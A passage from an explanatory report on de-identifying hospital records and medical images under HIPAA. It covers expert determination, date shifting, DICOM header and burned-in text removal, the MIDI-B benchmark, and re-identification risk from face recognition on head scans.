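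| Keyed hash | record number 4471902 | e5b07c19a4 |

Suppression can remove one value, a whole column or a patient's entire record. Generalisation replaces a value with a broader one, and is the main way to build groups of patients who look alike in the data. Perturbation replaces a value with a slightly wrong one while roughly preserving averages. Experts usually combine these methods. HHS also says that the data's usefulness has no bearing on whether they meet the standard, so an expert can't accept a higher risk because the company needs exact ages.

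Two large American platforms use these techniques. Cosmos, run by the records company Epic, holds more than 300 million patient records. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* (Howat, Martell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the de-identified version of Cosmos gives no location finer than the state and adds random noise to some values. *Semaglutide use linked to lower COVID-19 and influenza severity* (Matson, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data company nference shortens ZIP codes to two digits and records every body mass index above 40 as "40+".

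Date shifting solves the problem that safe harbour creates for a model of how illness develops. It moves all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, so Ellison's X-rays stay 14 days apart and the model can learn how fast her pneumonia cleared. Cosmos shifts each patient's dates forward, and nference shifts them back by 1 to 31 days. *The Veterans Affairs Precision Oncology Data Repository* describes a variant that drops calendar dates and counts days from an arbitrary anchor date for each patient. The hospital must apply the same shift to the dates inside the image files.

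Shifting dates gives only partial protection. If the hospital's 50,000 patients had one X-ray each, spread evenly over five years, about 27 would have theirs on any given day. With shifts of 1 to 31 days, someone who knows Ellison's true date would have to search 31 days of released dates, or about 850 patients. Her sex and a ten-year age band might cut that to 50 or so, and a second X-ray exactly 14 days earlier could leave only her. An expert should therefore treat the intervals as quasi-identifiers, especially for patients with many scans, although HHS rates this kind of detail as lower risk because few people can see a named source that contains it.

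Because expert determination permits keyed hashes, the hospital can give Ellison the same code each time it adds a scan. If the key leaks, anyone who obtains it can recover her record number as easily as from an unkeyed hash.

Grouping does not work on free text, because no two radiology reports are alike. The expert has to estimate what the cleaning software misses and how much a missed detail would reveal. Matson and colleagues report that nference's software detects more than 99% of identifiers and replaces them with invented details. If the hospital's 50,000 reports held four identifiers each, a 99% detection rate would miss 2,000 of them. Most would be harmless fragments such as a month or a ward, but the expert would have to find out how many are names.

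### Testing the result

El Emam and colleagues give one of the fullest published accounts of the whole procedure. In 2011 the Heritage Provider Network, a Californian health maintenance organisation, offered $3 million for the best model of how many days patients would spend in hospital the following year. Entrants could download three years of insurance claims on 113,000 patients. The team set a ceiling of 5%, or groups of 20, and worked out who might attack the data:

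- a neighbour, colleague or ex-spouse who knows the patient's age and sex and a few facts about their treatment
- someone with the California voter register
- someone with the state's database of hospital discharges, which researchers can buy

The neighbour was the hardest to guard against, because the voter register and the discharge database cover more people and so include more who resemble any given patient. The team therefore designed the alterations to protect against the neighbour, assuming that this person would know at most five values of each kind of detail in a patient's claims, such as five diagnoses.

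The team put ages into ten-year bands and replaced dates with the time since a patient's first claim of the year. It deleted some claims of patients who had unusually many. An independent analyst who attacked a pre-release version showed that doctors' patterns of treatment could reveal the hospital, so the team deleted a doctor's code wherever it estimated that fewer than 20 doctors shared the pattern. Heritage also decided that no risk was acceptable for patients with HIV, abortions or rare and visible conditions, so the team removed those patients.

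A programmer not involved in this work then wrote software to attack the result. The software picked a patient at random, allowed for the chance that the patient was not in the release, looked for records that matched the known details and guessed among them. It was right in 0.84% of 10,000 attempts. The team also changed its assumptions about what attackers know and found that the risk stayed acceptable.

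The team let 0.8% of records exceed the ceiling, because 0.8% of records at a 5% chance of re-identification each adds up to the same exposure as the 0.04% of people who are unique under safe harbour. The patients whom the team removed as high-risk for re-identification tended to be older, with more claims and longer hospital stays, and the contest was about predicting hospital stays. Removing a hospital's most recognisable patients may therefore remove the records most useful for training its model.

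### One company, or everyone

The regulation measures risk against an "anticipated recipient", so the same file can pass for one recipient and fail for another. Health Canada calculates the overall risk by multiplying the risk in the data by the risk in the setting. If every record looks the same as four others, the data risk is 1/5, or 20%. If an expert judged that there was a 1-in-50 chance that the company or a thief would try to match records to people, the overall risk would be 0.4%. For a public website, Health Canada assumes that nothing can reduce the risk in the setting, so the overall risk stays at 20%.

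The 1 in 50 is a judgement, and a lenient expert can make almost any dataset pass by lowering it, so it needs support from facts about the recipient. The expert should ask what other data the company holds, who on its staff can open the files, and whether the contract bans re-identification. HHS lets the expert count such a contract as protection. El Emam and colleagues counted contracts with Heritage's own laboratories and pharmacists. They did not count the promise every contest entrant had made not to re-identify anyone, because they doubted that anyone could enforce it around the world.

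An expert can also consider physical control of the data. Researchers using Cosmos can open individual records only inside a secure remote environment and can't export them. A review of clinical text, *What is the patient re-identification risk*, found no published method of re-identification that works where the host blocks outside data and admits only approved analysts. The hospital could apply the same kind of control to the radiologists' reports by having the company train its model inside the hospital's own system.

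An expert who approves that arrangement has not approved posting the reports online. The company's engineers have never heard of Ellison, but anyone in Canaan who remembers her pneumonia could search the public files for it. The hospital needs one finding for the company, given its contract and systems, and another for the open internet. If the contract lets the company pass the data on, the expert has to count whoever may receive them as anticipated recipients. Some determinations forbid passing the data on. Matson and colleagues report that nference can't release its underlying records because of the terms of its expert determination.

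### Expiry dates and combined releases

HIPAA does not require a determination to expire, but many experts set a time limit because computers improve and new sources of named data appear. An outside firm reassesses Cosmos every quarter. When a time limit runs out, HHS does not treat the data already released as inadequately protected, but it expects an expert to examine any further release to the same recipient in light of current conditions.

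This suits the company, which will receive new scans each year, but it does little for the public version. The hospital can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and later advances in matching will apply to those copies too. The expert who assesses the public release should therefore look many years ahead and leave a wider safety margin.

An expert must also consider what the recipient already has. HHS gives the example of one file with detailed locations and five-year age bands, and another with coarse locations and ages in days. Each may be safe alone, but the expert has to show that nobody can merge them. A code that follows a patient through successive releases can be enough to undo a protection. In an example from *Best Practices in Evolving Privacy Frameworks for Patient Age Data*, a file from five years ago gives a patient's age as 89 and today's file caps it at 90,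 so anyone with both files can work out that the patient is 94.

Individually harmless details add up in the same way. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* simulated clinicians describing a patient to a chatbot one general fact at a time, without using any of safe harbour's eighteen identifiers. By the end of the conversations, 79.9% of the simulated patients were in groups of fewer than five with the same details.

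Even if the hospital gives each patient a different study number and shifts the dates differently in its two releases, both contain the same X-ray. The company, or anyone who obtained its copy, could easily match the X-rays and combine the information about each patient from both releases. The expert therefore has to assess the public release together with the company's version.

If the hospital adds scans every month, it may not need a new determination each time. Participants in a 2023 workshop on medical images asked whether one risk analysis could cover a whole repository (*Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*). HHS's guidance refers to determinations about "the method that generated such a data set", which suggests that an expert may approve a procedure and let the hospital apply it to later batches. That approval depends on the later patients resembling the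 earlier ones, so a batch from a new children's clinic would need a new review.

### How far to trust the expert

Critics point out that anyone can offer the service. According to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, there is a shortage of both industry-accepted de-identification standards and trained, certified experts. HHS responds that OCR can examine an expert's record, but OCR would normally do so only after something had gone wrong. Until then, the hospital has to judge the expert's competence itself, and a hospital that needs an outside expert may not know enough to do that.

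The expert also works for whoever wants to release the data. Cook offers to protect privacy "while addressing your business needs". Company auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they can lose their licences. A de-identification expert mainly risks their reputation, while the hospital remains answerable to OCR for a bad determination. The hospital therefore has a reason to want a careful expert, but a data broker that HIPAA doesn't cover has much less reason to want one.

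Outsiders can rarely check an expert's determination, because the report goes to the client and, on request, to OCR. *Treatment Patterns of Long-Acting Somatostatin Analogs for Neuroendocrine Tumors*, a study of patient records licensed from the data company Merative, includes a typical statement that an independent third party certified the databases as meeting HIPAA's statistical standard. The statement gives neither the expert's name nor the level of risk.

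An expert's report can clearly be published. Project Data Sphere (2023), which shares data from cancer trials, published one expert's explanation of how they de-identified specific datasets. Health Canada requires an anonymisation report, without personal information, to accompany the trial documents it posts. A published report should leave out the hash key and anything else that would help an attacker reverse the changes. It can still give the ceiling on risk, the attackers considered and the measured risk, as El Emam and colleagues did. A hospital can require these disclosures in the expert's contract.

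There is little evidence on how well expert determination works. The review of clinical text cites six known attacks on health data, and only one targeted data that met a recognised standard. That attack, the Kwok and Lafky test, had a re-identification rate of 0.013%, but it tested data de-identified under safe harbour. The small number of published attacks is weak evidence of safety, since a data broker who succeeded would have no reason to announce it.

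*Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets*, the nearest thing to an audit, scored 70 shared clinical trial datasets, 31 open to anyone and 39 under controlled access. In 53 of them, every record had a re-identification risk above 5% if the attacker knew that a certain person took part. The open datasets did about as badly as the controlled ones (24 of 31 against 29 of 39), although data that anyone can download would seem to call for stricter treatment. If the attacker didn't know who took part, every record exceeded 5% in only 11 datasets.

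The scores show that data custodians often release files well above the risk ceilings that regulators recommend. They are not evidence that anyone broke HIPAA, which may not have applied to many of these datasets, and small groups are hard to avoid because trials are small. The hospital can guard against this cheaply by paying someone other than its expert, as Heritage did, to try to re-identify patients in the public version before it goes online.

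## Medical images: identifiers in file headers and printed on the picture

The hospital's X-rays and head CTs are stored in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, which includes a header of labelled fields with each picture. Viewing software reads the header to show whose scan it is, when it was taken and how to display it. The scanner and the hospital's scheduling system fill in most of these fields automatically. Renaming Margaret Ellison's file from "ME_chest_4471902" to "P-20817" doesn't change the header, which still contains her name.

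Every field has a two-part number called a tag. If the first part is even, the DICOM standard defines the field. If it is odd, the field is private, and the scanner's manufacturer decides what goes in it. The table shows some fields from Ellison's file and the matching items on the safe-harbour list.

| Field and tag | Ellison's file | Safe-harbour item |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's Name (0010,0010) | ELLISON^MARGARET | 1, names |
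| Patient ID (0010,0020) | 4471902 | 8, record numbers |
| Patient's Birth Date (0010,0030) | 19310314 | 3, dates |
| Study Date (0008,0020) | 20240602 | 3, dates |
| Accession Number (0008,0050) | R24-118730 | 18, other unique codes |
| Device Serial Number (0018,1000) | 77A2043 | 13, device identifiers (disputed) |
| Study Instance UID (0020,000D) | a long number ending 20240602093155 | 18, and perhaps 3 |
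| Study Description (0008,1030) | Chest 2 views, Mrs Ellison | 1, names |
| Additional Patient History (0010,21B0) | Pacemaker PK88213, ran bank in Canaan | 2, 13 and 18 |
| Private field (0019,1023) | known only to the manufacturer | possibly any |

The UID, or unique identifier, is a string of digits unique to the study. Each series and each image also has its own. A UID identifies images rather than a person, but anyone who can search the hospital's archive can use it to find Ellison. Some machines, including this one, build UIDs from the date and time, so the number can also reveal when she had the X-ray.

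When a hospital deletes an identifier from an image file, a copy may remain in the header. For example, when a hospital imports a scan from another clinic, its software often replaces the clinic's patient number and saves the old one in a field for original values. Some files also include a thumbnail that still shows any writing removed from the full picture.

### The standard's own rules for removing identifiers

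The security part of the DICOM standard includes rules for de-identifying a file. The basic profile in a recent edition, the DICOM Standards Committee's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), lists several hundred fields and gives an action for each, such as deleting the field, blanking it or replacing its contents with a dummy value. Software must replace each unique identifier (UID) with a new one, and use the same replacement wherever the old one appeared, so that the slices of a CT scan can still be grouped together.

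The Committee calls the basic profile "extremely conservative", which is true of how it treats the header. It removes the patient's sex, the year of the scan and the doctors' names, all of which safe harbour lets the hospital keep. But it doesn't cover the picture itself, so software can follow the profile perfectly and still leave the name "ELLISON, M" in the corner of the X-ray.

*Attribute Confidentiality Profiles* (2026), the Committee's annex that contains the profile, warns that using the profile "does not guarantee that all individually identifying information will be removed". The software must also write YES in a field called Patient Identity Removed. A company that receives the files can treat that YES as a record that someone ran the software, but not as proof that it removed all the identifying information.

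The Committee also defines options that modify the basic profile, either to remove more information or to keep some that is useful. The last column below is an interpretation of HHS's rules, because the Committee leaves users to interpret their own country's law.

| Option | What it does | Does it fit safe harbour? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Pixel Data | removes identifying text from the picture | yes, and essential where there is such text |
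| Clean Descriptors | keeps comments and descriptions without the identifiers | yes, if no listed identifier survives |
| Retain Patient Characteristics | keeps age, sex, height and weight | yes, if ages over 89 become 90 |
| Retain Safe Private | keeps private fields known to be harmless | yes, if the hospital has checked them |
| Retain Institution Identity | keeps the hospital's name and address | probably the name, but the address is riskier |
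| Retain Device Identity | keeps the scanner's serial number | disputed |
| Retain Modified Dates | coarsens or shifts dates | year only, yes; shifted dates need an expert |
| Retain Full Dates | keeps the real dates | no; needs an expert or a limited data set |
| Retain UIDs | keeps the original UIDs | no, on a cautious reading; needs an expert |

Whether the scanner's serial number must be removed is disputed because the X-ray machine belongs to the hospital, whereas the pacemaker belongs to Ellison. The Cancer Imaging Archive, a large public collection of scans, lists "Retain Device Identity" among the options it applies. The hospital can avoid the question by replacing the serial numbers with labels such as A, B and C, which still let the company correct for differences between machines.

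The UID row is also debatable, since the Committee itself says that a UID "is not the same as a unique identifier of an individual". There is little reason to rely on this distinction, because software can easily replace UIDs with random numbers.

Dates are harder to handle because a DICOM date field needs a day and a month as well as a year. A hospital that wants to keep only the year 2024 has to make up the rest. The Committee suggests setting every date to the first day of the year, which would give Ellison's X-ray the date 20240101. In the forum thread *Date anonymization in DICOM* (Pampana Biancheri and Malaterre, 2025), one participant argued that safe harbour forbids any day or month, and another replied by suggesting the Committee's option. If every X-ray from 2024 has the same date, the recipient learns only the year, so the first participant's reading seems too strict. The hospital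 should still tell recipients that the day and month are fillers.

Shifting dates while preserving the intervals between them is harder to defend under safe harbour, for the reasons already given. The Cancer Imaging Archive's *De-identification of DICOM dates* describes one version, which counts the days from an anchor date, such as the day a patient joined a trial, and adds them to 1 January 1960. A scan taken 14 days after the anchor date becomes 15 January 1960, which is clearly not the real date because CT scanners did not exist then. The archive is widely respected, but its practice doesn't settle whether HHS would accept the method.

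Free-text fields need to be deleted or carefully cleaned. The Committee's example is a description that reads "CT chest abdomen pelvis - 55F Dr. Smith". Software can keep only the words known to be harmless, leaving "CT chest abdomen pelvis", but it may mishandle a word that is both a name and a body part, as in "Dr. Hand". A model that looks for pneumonia rarely needs these fields, so the hospital loses little by deleting them.

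The hospital faces a similar choice about private fields. The Committee publishes a list of those it thinks are safe, such as the speed of a CT scanner's table, but says that manufacturers do not guarantee their safety. The hospital could also build a new header containing only the fields the company needs, such as pixel size. That is safer than deleting fields known to be risky, because a manufacturer may add a field nobody anticipated. Converting the X-rays to an ordinary picture format would discard the header, along with some useful technical detail. Neither approach removes text printed on the picture.

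### Writing on the picture

Burned-in text is part of the picture itself. Ultrasound machines routinely print the patient's name and the date on each frame. Scanning an old X-ray film also copies whatever a technician wrote or stamped on it. A screen capture includes everything on the screen, and a scan of a pathology slide may come with a photograph of the slide's label.

CT images don't normally contain burned-in text, according to the DICOM Standards Committee. But the folder for a head CT may also include a screen capture, such as a radiation dose summary, with the patient's name at the top. The Committee says cleaning the pictures is unnecessary for most types of scan. The stricter *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (Clunie, Flanders and colleagues, 2023) advises assessing every type of image before a public release, and lists labels attached to the patient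 and jewellery with words on it among the risks.

Software cleans a picture in three steps:

1. Optical character recognition finds areas that look like writing and converts them to text.
2. A second program decides which of the text is identifying. It may compare it with the name and dates in the header, search for patterns such as telephone numbers, or use a language model.
3. The software paints over those areas.

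The second step depends on the header, so the software has to read the header before deleting anything from it. In the third step, the software must change the picture itself, because the recipient's viewer may not show a black box laid over the name as a separate layer.

The hospital could skip the second step and black out all writing on the image, an approach the Committee accepts. The image would then lose the "L" or "R" that shows which side of the chest is which, along with notes on the patient's position, such as "semi-upright", that help a radiologist read it.

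### The chest X-rays that Google did not release

In the best-known failure to remove identifiers from medical images, Google cancelled the release of more than 100,000 chest X-rays two days before it planned to post them. MacMillan and Bensinger (2019) reported in the *Washington Post* that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had supplied the X-rays, called Google to say that some still contained details that could identify patients.

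Accounts of the *Post* story differ on the size of the dataset. Advisory Board's *Google was set to publicly share over 100,000 chest X-rays* (2019) reports 112,000 images from more than 30,000 patients, many with lung disease. AuntMinnie's *Google pulled out of NIH x-ray dataset project in 2017* reports 122,000 images and says that Google and NIH staff had worked together that summer to remove personal data. Google planned to host the images on its cloud service and use them to demonstrate its machine-learning software. The call came on 19 July 2017. Health Imaging's *Google axed release of vast x-ray dataset following NIH privacy concerns* says the two teams had failed to erase dates and jewellery.

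Google told the *Post* that it had decided not to host the images "out of an abundance of caution", according to *Google was about to post X-rays with personal data online* (Becker's Hospital Review). NIH later released more than 100,000 chest X-rays itself, according to *NIH releases massive database of chest x-rays* (AuntMinnie).

Identifiers visible in an X-ray, such as a date printed on the film or a necklace that spells a name, remain after the file headers are deleted. The necklace shows up white, and software that looks for printed labels can easily miss it.

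The episode also shows that identifiers can reach a company before publication, since Google already had the images when NIH called. NIH's research hospital doesn't charge patients, so HIPAA may not have applied to it, but HIPAA does apply to the hospital in this example. If that hospital wants to send partly de-identified X-rays to the company so that they can finish removing the identifiers together, the company must already be its business associate.

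### The MIDI-B challenge

De-identification software is hard to test in public because real patients' files would expose their identifiers. The Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark (MIDI-B) avoided this problem by using fake identifiers. The US National Cancer Institute ran it in 2024 with a medical-imaging society and Sage Bionetworks, a research non-profit.

Rutherford, Nolan and colleagues made the files from 53,581 images of 538 patients in The Cancer Imaging Archive, which had already removed the real identifiers (*Medical Image De-Identification Resources*, 2025). They invented names, record numbers and dates and inserted them where the archive's staff had found real ones that were missed in the past. They used real addresses from public datasets, because some software can recognise a fake address and ignore it. As they inserted each identifier, they recorded what a tool should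 do about it, which gave them an answer key.

*Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest between de-identification tools. Eighty people registered, and ten teams finished. Teams had a month to adjust their tools on 23,921 images from 216 patients, then a week for the final test on 29,660 images from 322 other patients. Each team could submit once. Tools were scored on the share of 581,265 required actions they got right, and scores ranged from 97.91% to 99.93%. A series of images counted as wrong if any image in it was wrong.

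Those figures overstate how well the tool removed identifiers, because most of the checks (491,433, across four of the ten kinds) tested whether it had left harmless content alone. A program that copied every file unchanged would pass nearly all of those and score about 84% overall.

Only 5,816 checks, 1% of the total, tested whether a tool had removed text it should have removed. The best team on that measure failed 103 of them (1.8%), the overall winner 142 (2.4%) and the worst team 1,338 (23%). Many of those failures involved private fields that the archive's staff would have deleted, and not all of them held an identifier on HHS's list.

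The next table covers only the checks that the organisers tied to safe harbour. It combines Pei and colleagues' error counts with the check counts that the runner-up team published.

| Identifier | Checks per team | Winner's failures | Average failure rate, ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 676 | 14 | 1.8% |
| Places smaller than a state | 32 | 6 | 12.8% |
| Dates and ages | 2,818 | 3 | 0.2% |
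| Telephone numbers | 20 | 2 | 9.5% |
| Social Security numbers | 149 | 0 | 4.2% |
| Record numbers | 658 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Other unique codes, mostly UIDs | 41,578 | 0 | 0.06% |

Tools did best on UIDs and dates, which are mostly in predictable fields, and worst on places and telephone numbers, though there were few of those to find. One tool was supposed to remove a fake Social Security number from the description "BREAST ROUTINE for MASS for 311-25-3722", but it deleted the word "MASS" and kept the number.

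The final round had only 15 checks for text burned into the image, which Pei and colleagues say is too few to judge the tools. Four teams passed them all, but the overall winner failed 11. In some of the failures that Pei and colleagues illustrate, the software left a date of birth on the image, or removed the surname but left the first name. Six teams also painted over parts of images that they should have left alone, and one of them damaged 864 images. If all ten kinds of check had counted equally, the winner would have scored 92.39% and come eighth.

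The challenge has other gaps that matter to the hospital. Rutherford and colleagues put burned-in text only on X-rays and mammograms, so the results don't show how well tools remove it from ultrasound images, where it is most common. The scoring program covered seven of the eighteen kinds of identifier. It checked that each date had changed, but not that a tool had shifted all of one patient's dates by the same amount. A tool could therefore pass and still destroy the intervals between a patient's dates, which the company needs.

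### What the developers reported

*A DICOM Image De-identification Algorithm in the MIDI-B Challenge* (Jiang, Xie and Wan, 2025) describes the runner-up tool, which used 53 hand-written patterns to search the headers and a Microsoft cloud service to read text in the pictures. The tool passed all 15 checks for text burned into the images and damaged no images. It took almost 42 hours to process the test set and spent 99% of that time on the pictures, at about five seconds each.

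At that speed, the hospital's 50,000 X-rays would take about three days. Its 2,000 head CTs would take another 23 days if each had 200 slices, although the hospital could split the work between several machines. The owner of the cloud service would also have to be the hospital's business associate.

Bufano and Kotter (2025), in *Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images*, built a much faster tool at the University Medical Center Freiburg, which processed the same images in 95 minutes on a computer with no special hardware. It deletes any writing that at least roughly matches a name, date or number in the header. They report excellent results on X-rays and mammograms but poor ones on CT, where the software mistook patterns in the tissue for writing.

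Bufano and Kotter also say that the tool recognised personal data very well and places slightly less well. But Pei and colleagues counted no failures by Bufano and Kotter's team in the 32 checks on places, 26 in the 149 on Social Security numbers and 27 in the 658 on record numbers. A hospital should not rely only on the developers' description when choosing a tool.

Both teams improved their tools by studying the practice images. Bufano and Kotter's score rose from 98.45 to 99.86 after they added words from those images. Jiang, Xie and Wan warn that their tool may do worse on other data. The hospital's machines, staff abbreviations and private fields will differ from the archive's, so the score will probably be lower until the hospital tunes the tool on its own files.

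### What 99.9% leaves behind

Suppose each of the hospital's 50,000 X-rays has ten fields that identify the patient, and software cleans 99.9% of those fields correctly. Of the 500,000 identifiers, 500 would remain. If each were in a different file, one patient in a hundred would still have an identifier in the released data. Even at 99.99%, 50 identifiers would remain.

As with the written reports, safe harbour sets no acceptable error rate, so every file that kept a listed identifier would still be PHI. An expert can be more flexible, since a leftover month is less likely to identify a patient than a leftover name. But the expert has to know which identifiers the software missed, and an overall score like those in MIDI-B doesn't show that.

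The 500 would probably not be scattered at random, because software tends to make the same mistake on every file with the same quirk. One MIDI-B team failed 45 checks on names when Pei and colleagues counted by series, but 7,829 when they counted by image, because the same error was repeated across long stacks of slices. If one old X-ray machine writes the patient's name in an unusual field that the software misses, every file from that machine will keep the name.

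To find errors, the hospital should check some files from every machine, department and year, rather than opening 300 at random. For the headers, it can list every distinct value in each field and have someone read the list. There may be 50,000 study descriptions, but most will be repeats of entries like "Chest 2 views", so a surname will be easy to spot in the list.

A person needs to look at the pictures. Rutherford and colleagues describe how staff at The Cancer Imaging Archive inspect both the header values and the pictures of the scans it publishes. At ten seconds each, checking the hospital's 50,000 X-rays would take one person only about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks. That person will also notice a necklace if they are looking for one.

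## Medical images: when the anatomy itself identifies the patient

A head CT is a stack of cross-sections, each showing the skin as the border between tissue and air. Ordinary viewing software can join those borders into a surface that looks like the patient's face, even after the hospital has removed identifiers from the file header and painted over any text burned into the images. A chest X-ray doesn't show the face, but each person's ribs, spine and heart look slightly different, and software can use those differences to tell that two X-rays are of the same patient.

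Three items on the safe-harbour list might cover anatomy. HHS Office for Civil Rights gives them in these words:

- item 16, "Biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints"
- item 17, "Full-face photographs and any comparable images"
- item 18, "Any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code"

None of the ten questions on safe harbour in HHS's guidance is about images, so the hospital has to rely on the wording of the listed identifiers and on evidence of what software can do with a scan.

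### Matching a head scan to a photograph

Early attempts to match faces rebuilt from scans to photographs had modest success. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) cites a test in which Google's Picasa software correctly matched 27.5% of faces rebuilt from CT scans. People who tried the task by eye with MRI scans matched about 40% correctly, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

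In 2019 Schwarz and colleagues used a much better tool, Microsoft's commercial face-recognition service. They rebuilt faces from the research MRI scans of 84 volunteers, took five photographs of each volunteer, and had the service rank the scans by how well they matched the photographs. The right scan came first for 70 volunteers (83%) and was in the top five for 80 (95%). A random guess would have been right about 1% of the time. In 2021 the team repeated the test with 157 people and a newer version of the service, which matched 97% of them correctly.

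Later tests covered other kinds of scan. The workshop summary gives these match rates for intact scans and for the same kinds of scan after the team's tool, mri_reface, replaced each face with an average one.

| Scan | Face intact | Face replaced |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 97–98% | 8% |
| CT | 78% | 5% |
| PET | 32–41% | 0–3.5% |

The recognition rate for the hospital's routine CTs would probably be lower than 78%. Clunie and colleagues note that an ordinary brain CT may leave out part of the face and often uses thick slices, which give a coarse surface. In one study they cite, recognition rates differed more than fivefold between slices 3.5 mm and 6 mm thick. But software can fill in a missing part of the face before matching, so a scan that stops at the nose may still identify the patient.

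Microsoft has since restricted access to its service. Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (*Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, 2025) therefore tested free software that anyone can download, using MRI scans and tablet photographs of 182 people aged 30 to over 90. The best free software matched 59% of them, compared with 92% to 98% for commercial systems. The restriction makes an attack harder, but not enough for the hospital to rely on it.

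### A small test and a real search

In all these experiments, everyone in the photographs also had a scan in the set. A real attacker may not know whether a person's scan is in the set, and may have to search a larger one. The difficulty also depends on whether the attacker starts with a photograph or a scan. Suppose a dataset contains head CTs from 2,000 patients, including Margaret Ellison. A neighbour who has her photograph can look for her scan among those 2,000. Identifying her from the scan is much harder for a stranger, who must search photographs of everyone who might have been a patient.

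Jwa and colleagues estimated how quickly matching accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows. No dataset has enough paired scans and photographs to test this directly, so they simulated people as lists of random numbers and added enough noise to reproduce the match rates from the 2021 study. They set the sizes of the larger candidate pools using population counts for the Pittsburgh area.

| Candidates | Who they are | Face removed | Face removed, then rebuilt |
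|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | the 2021 study | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 | Black women aged 25–29 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 | women aged 25–29 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 865,000 | adults aged 20–49 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

The figures fall roughly on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales. On that line, the neighbour searching 2,000 scans would find Ellison's about 1.8% of the time if the hospital had removed the faces, and about 14% if the neighbour could rebuild the removed faces. These estimates are rough because they come from research MRI and simulated people. Jwa and colleagues did not simulate intact faces, so their results support releasing defaced scans but don't show that releasing intact ones is safe.

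The table also shows that the spreadsheet usually distributed with the images can make patients easier to identify. Age band, sex and race together cut the Pittsburgh pool from 865,000 to 6,500.

In 2023 Clunie and colleagues knew of no successful attack that used face recognition on public head scans, although large numbers of scans had been openly available for years. As with other kinds of health data, a successful attacker might have kept quiet. Clunie and colleagues also warned that celebrities and people with unusual faces are at greater risk because they are easier to recognise.

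### Removing the face, and rebuilding it

Defacing tools delete the face, slice it off along a plane, blur it, or replace it with an average face. Blurring is the weakest choice. The workshop summary reports that researchers have restored blurred faces, although *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) lists blurring among methods that prevent re-identification.

Schwarz and colleagues also tested three common tools for deleting faces from scans in 2021. Microsoft's service still matched 10% of the scans defaced by two of the tools and 3% of those defaced by the third. The tools had left part of the face in 11%, 13% and 3% of scans, and the service was highly accurate on those. So most of the matches probably came from scans where the tool had visibly failed, which a person checking each result would have caught.

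A visual check does not protect against someone rebuilding the face. When the team filled the gap with an average face, the service matched 28% to 38% of the scans, presumably because the rest of the head still partly reflected the person's own shape. More recent methods use generative models trained on many intact scans to produce a plausible face for a scan that lacks one. Vanderbilt University's *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI* (2025) describes such a method and questions whether defacing still protects privacy. A rebuilt face helps an attacker only if it resembles the patient and not just a believable stranger, but these models will improve.

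### What defacing costs

A good defacing tool does little harm to brain research. According to the workshop summary, mri_reface changed measurements of grey matter volume by less than they differ between two ordinary scans of the same person. The tool doesn't alter the brain, but its developers explain that measuring software aligns the head with a standard template, partly by the nose, and then classifies each tissue by comparing brightness across the whole image. Another tool, MiDeFace, made no significant difference to measurements in 41 people, except that the estimated volume inside the skull fell by 0.1%. Some other tools removed brain tissue from the image or left part of the face in it.

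The results are worse for CT and for disease near the face. O'Sullivan-Steben, Galarneau and Kildea (2025), in *Development of a defacing algorithm*, describe an earlier study that tested eight public defacing tools on scans of head and neck cancer. Five could not deface a CT at all because they were designed for MRI. The other three could, but a model trained and tested on the defaced scans was significantly worse at outlining anatomy than one that used the originals.

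One defacing tool removes only the part of the face level with the eyes and above, leaving the jaw, mouth and neck, where most head and neck cancers grow. Commercial software outlined organs below the removed part exactly as it had before the removal. For organs level with the removed part, the old and new outlines overlapped by more than 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

O'Sullivan-Steben and colleagues tested whether defacing protects privacy by using free face-recognition software to compare the faces in two CTs from each of 70 patients, usually taken at least a week apart. The software matched 97% of patients before defacing and 4% after. This is encouraging, but the test used only one recognition program and compared scans with other scans, not with photographs. The defacing tool also leaves the mouth and chin in the scan, and better software might be able to use them. The tool needs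 an outline of the eyes, which radiotherapy staff draw routinely but the hospital's ordinary head CTs won't have.

### Matching two scans of the same person

Packhäuser and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise when different chest X-rays in one large public collection came from the same person. Clunie and colleagues call the result "unremarkable" because they would have been surprised if it were impossible. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026) addresses the same problem for brain scans in different datasets, and forensic researchers have tried to identify people from CTs of the lower spine.

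Matching two images shows that they come from the same person, but it reveals who that person is only if one of the images has a name attached. *Modified MRI Anonymization (De-Facing) for Improved MEG Coregistration* makes this point about the folds of the brain, which could probably identify someone whose face has been removed from the scan, but only to a person who already has another scan of them. Named photographs of faces are easy to find, while named chest X-rays are mostly in hospital archives, where anyone with access can usually read the patient's record anyway. This is the main reason to treat a head CT more strictly than a chest X-ray, even though both are unique to the patient.

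Matching can still do harm without a name, because it lets an attacker combine records from different X-rays of the same patient. If another hospital has published an X-ray of Ellison with her age and county, someone could match it to the one from 2024 and link those details to her pacemaker and pneumonia.

The image also reveals facts that the hospital has removed from the record. Clunie and colleagues report that software can estimate an adult's age from a brain MRI with an average error of four or five years, and from a chest X-ray about as accurately. Such software could guess that Ellison is in her nineties, although safe harbour only lets the hospital write "90 or older". Software can also predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, which radiologists can't do.

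Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, asked brain-imaging researchers to rate how likely different kinds of data are to identify a person. In the first round, 20 of the 22 researchers listed raw structural scans of the head, and their median rating was 5 out of 5. In the next round, Pernet and colleagues separated the chance of naming a person from the chance of distinguishing them from others. They call data "distinctive" if it can distinguish a person from others but there is no obvious way to name that person. The researchers rated only brain data, but a chest X-ray fits that description.

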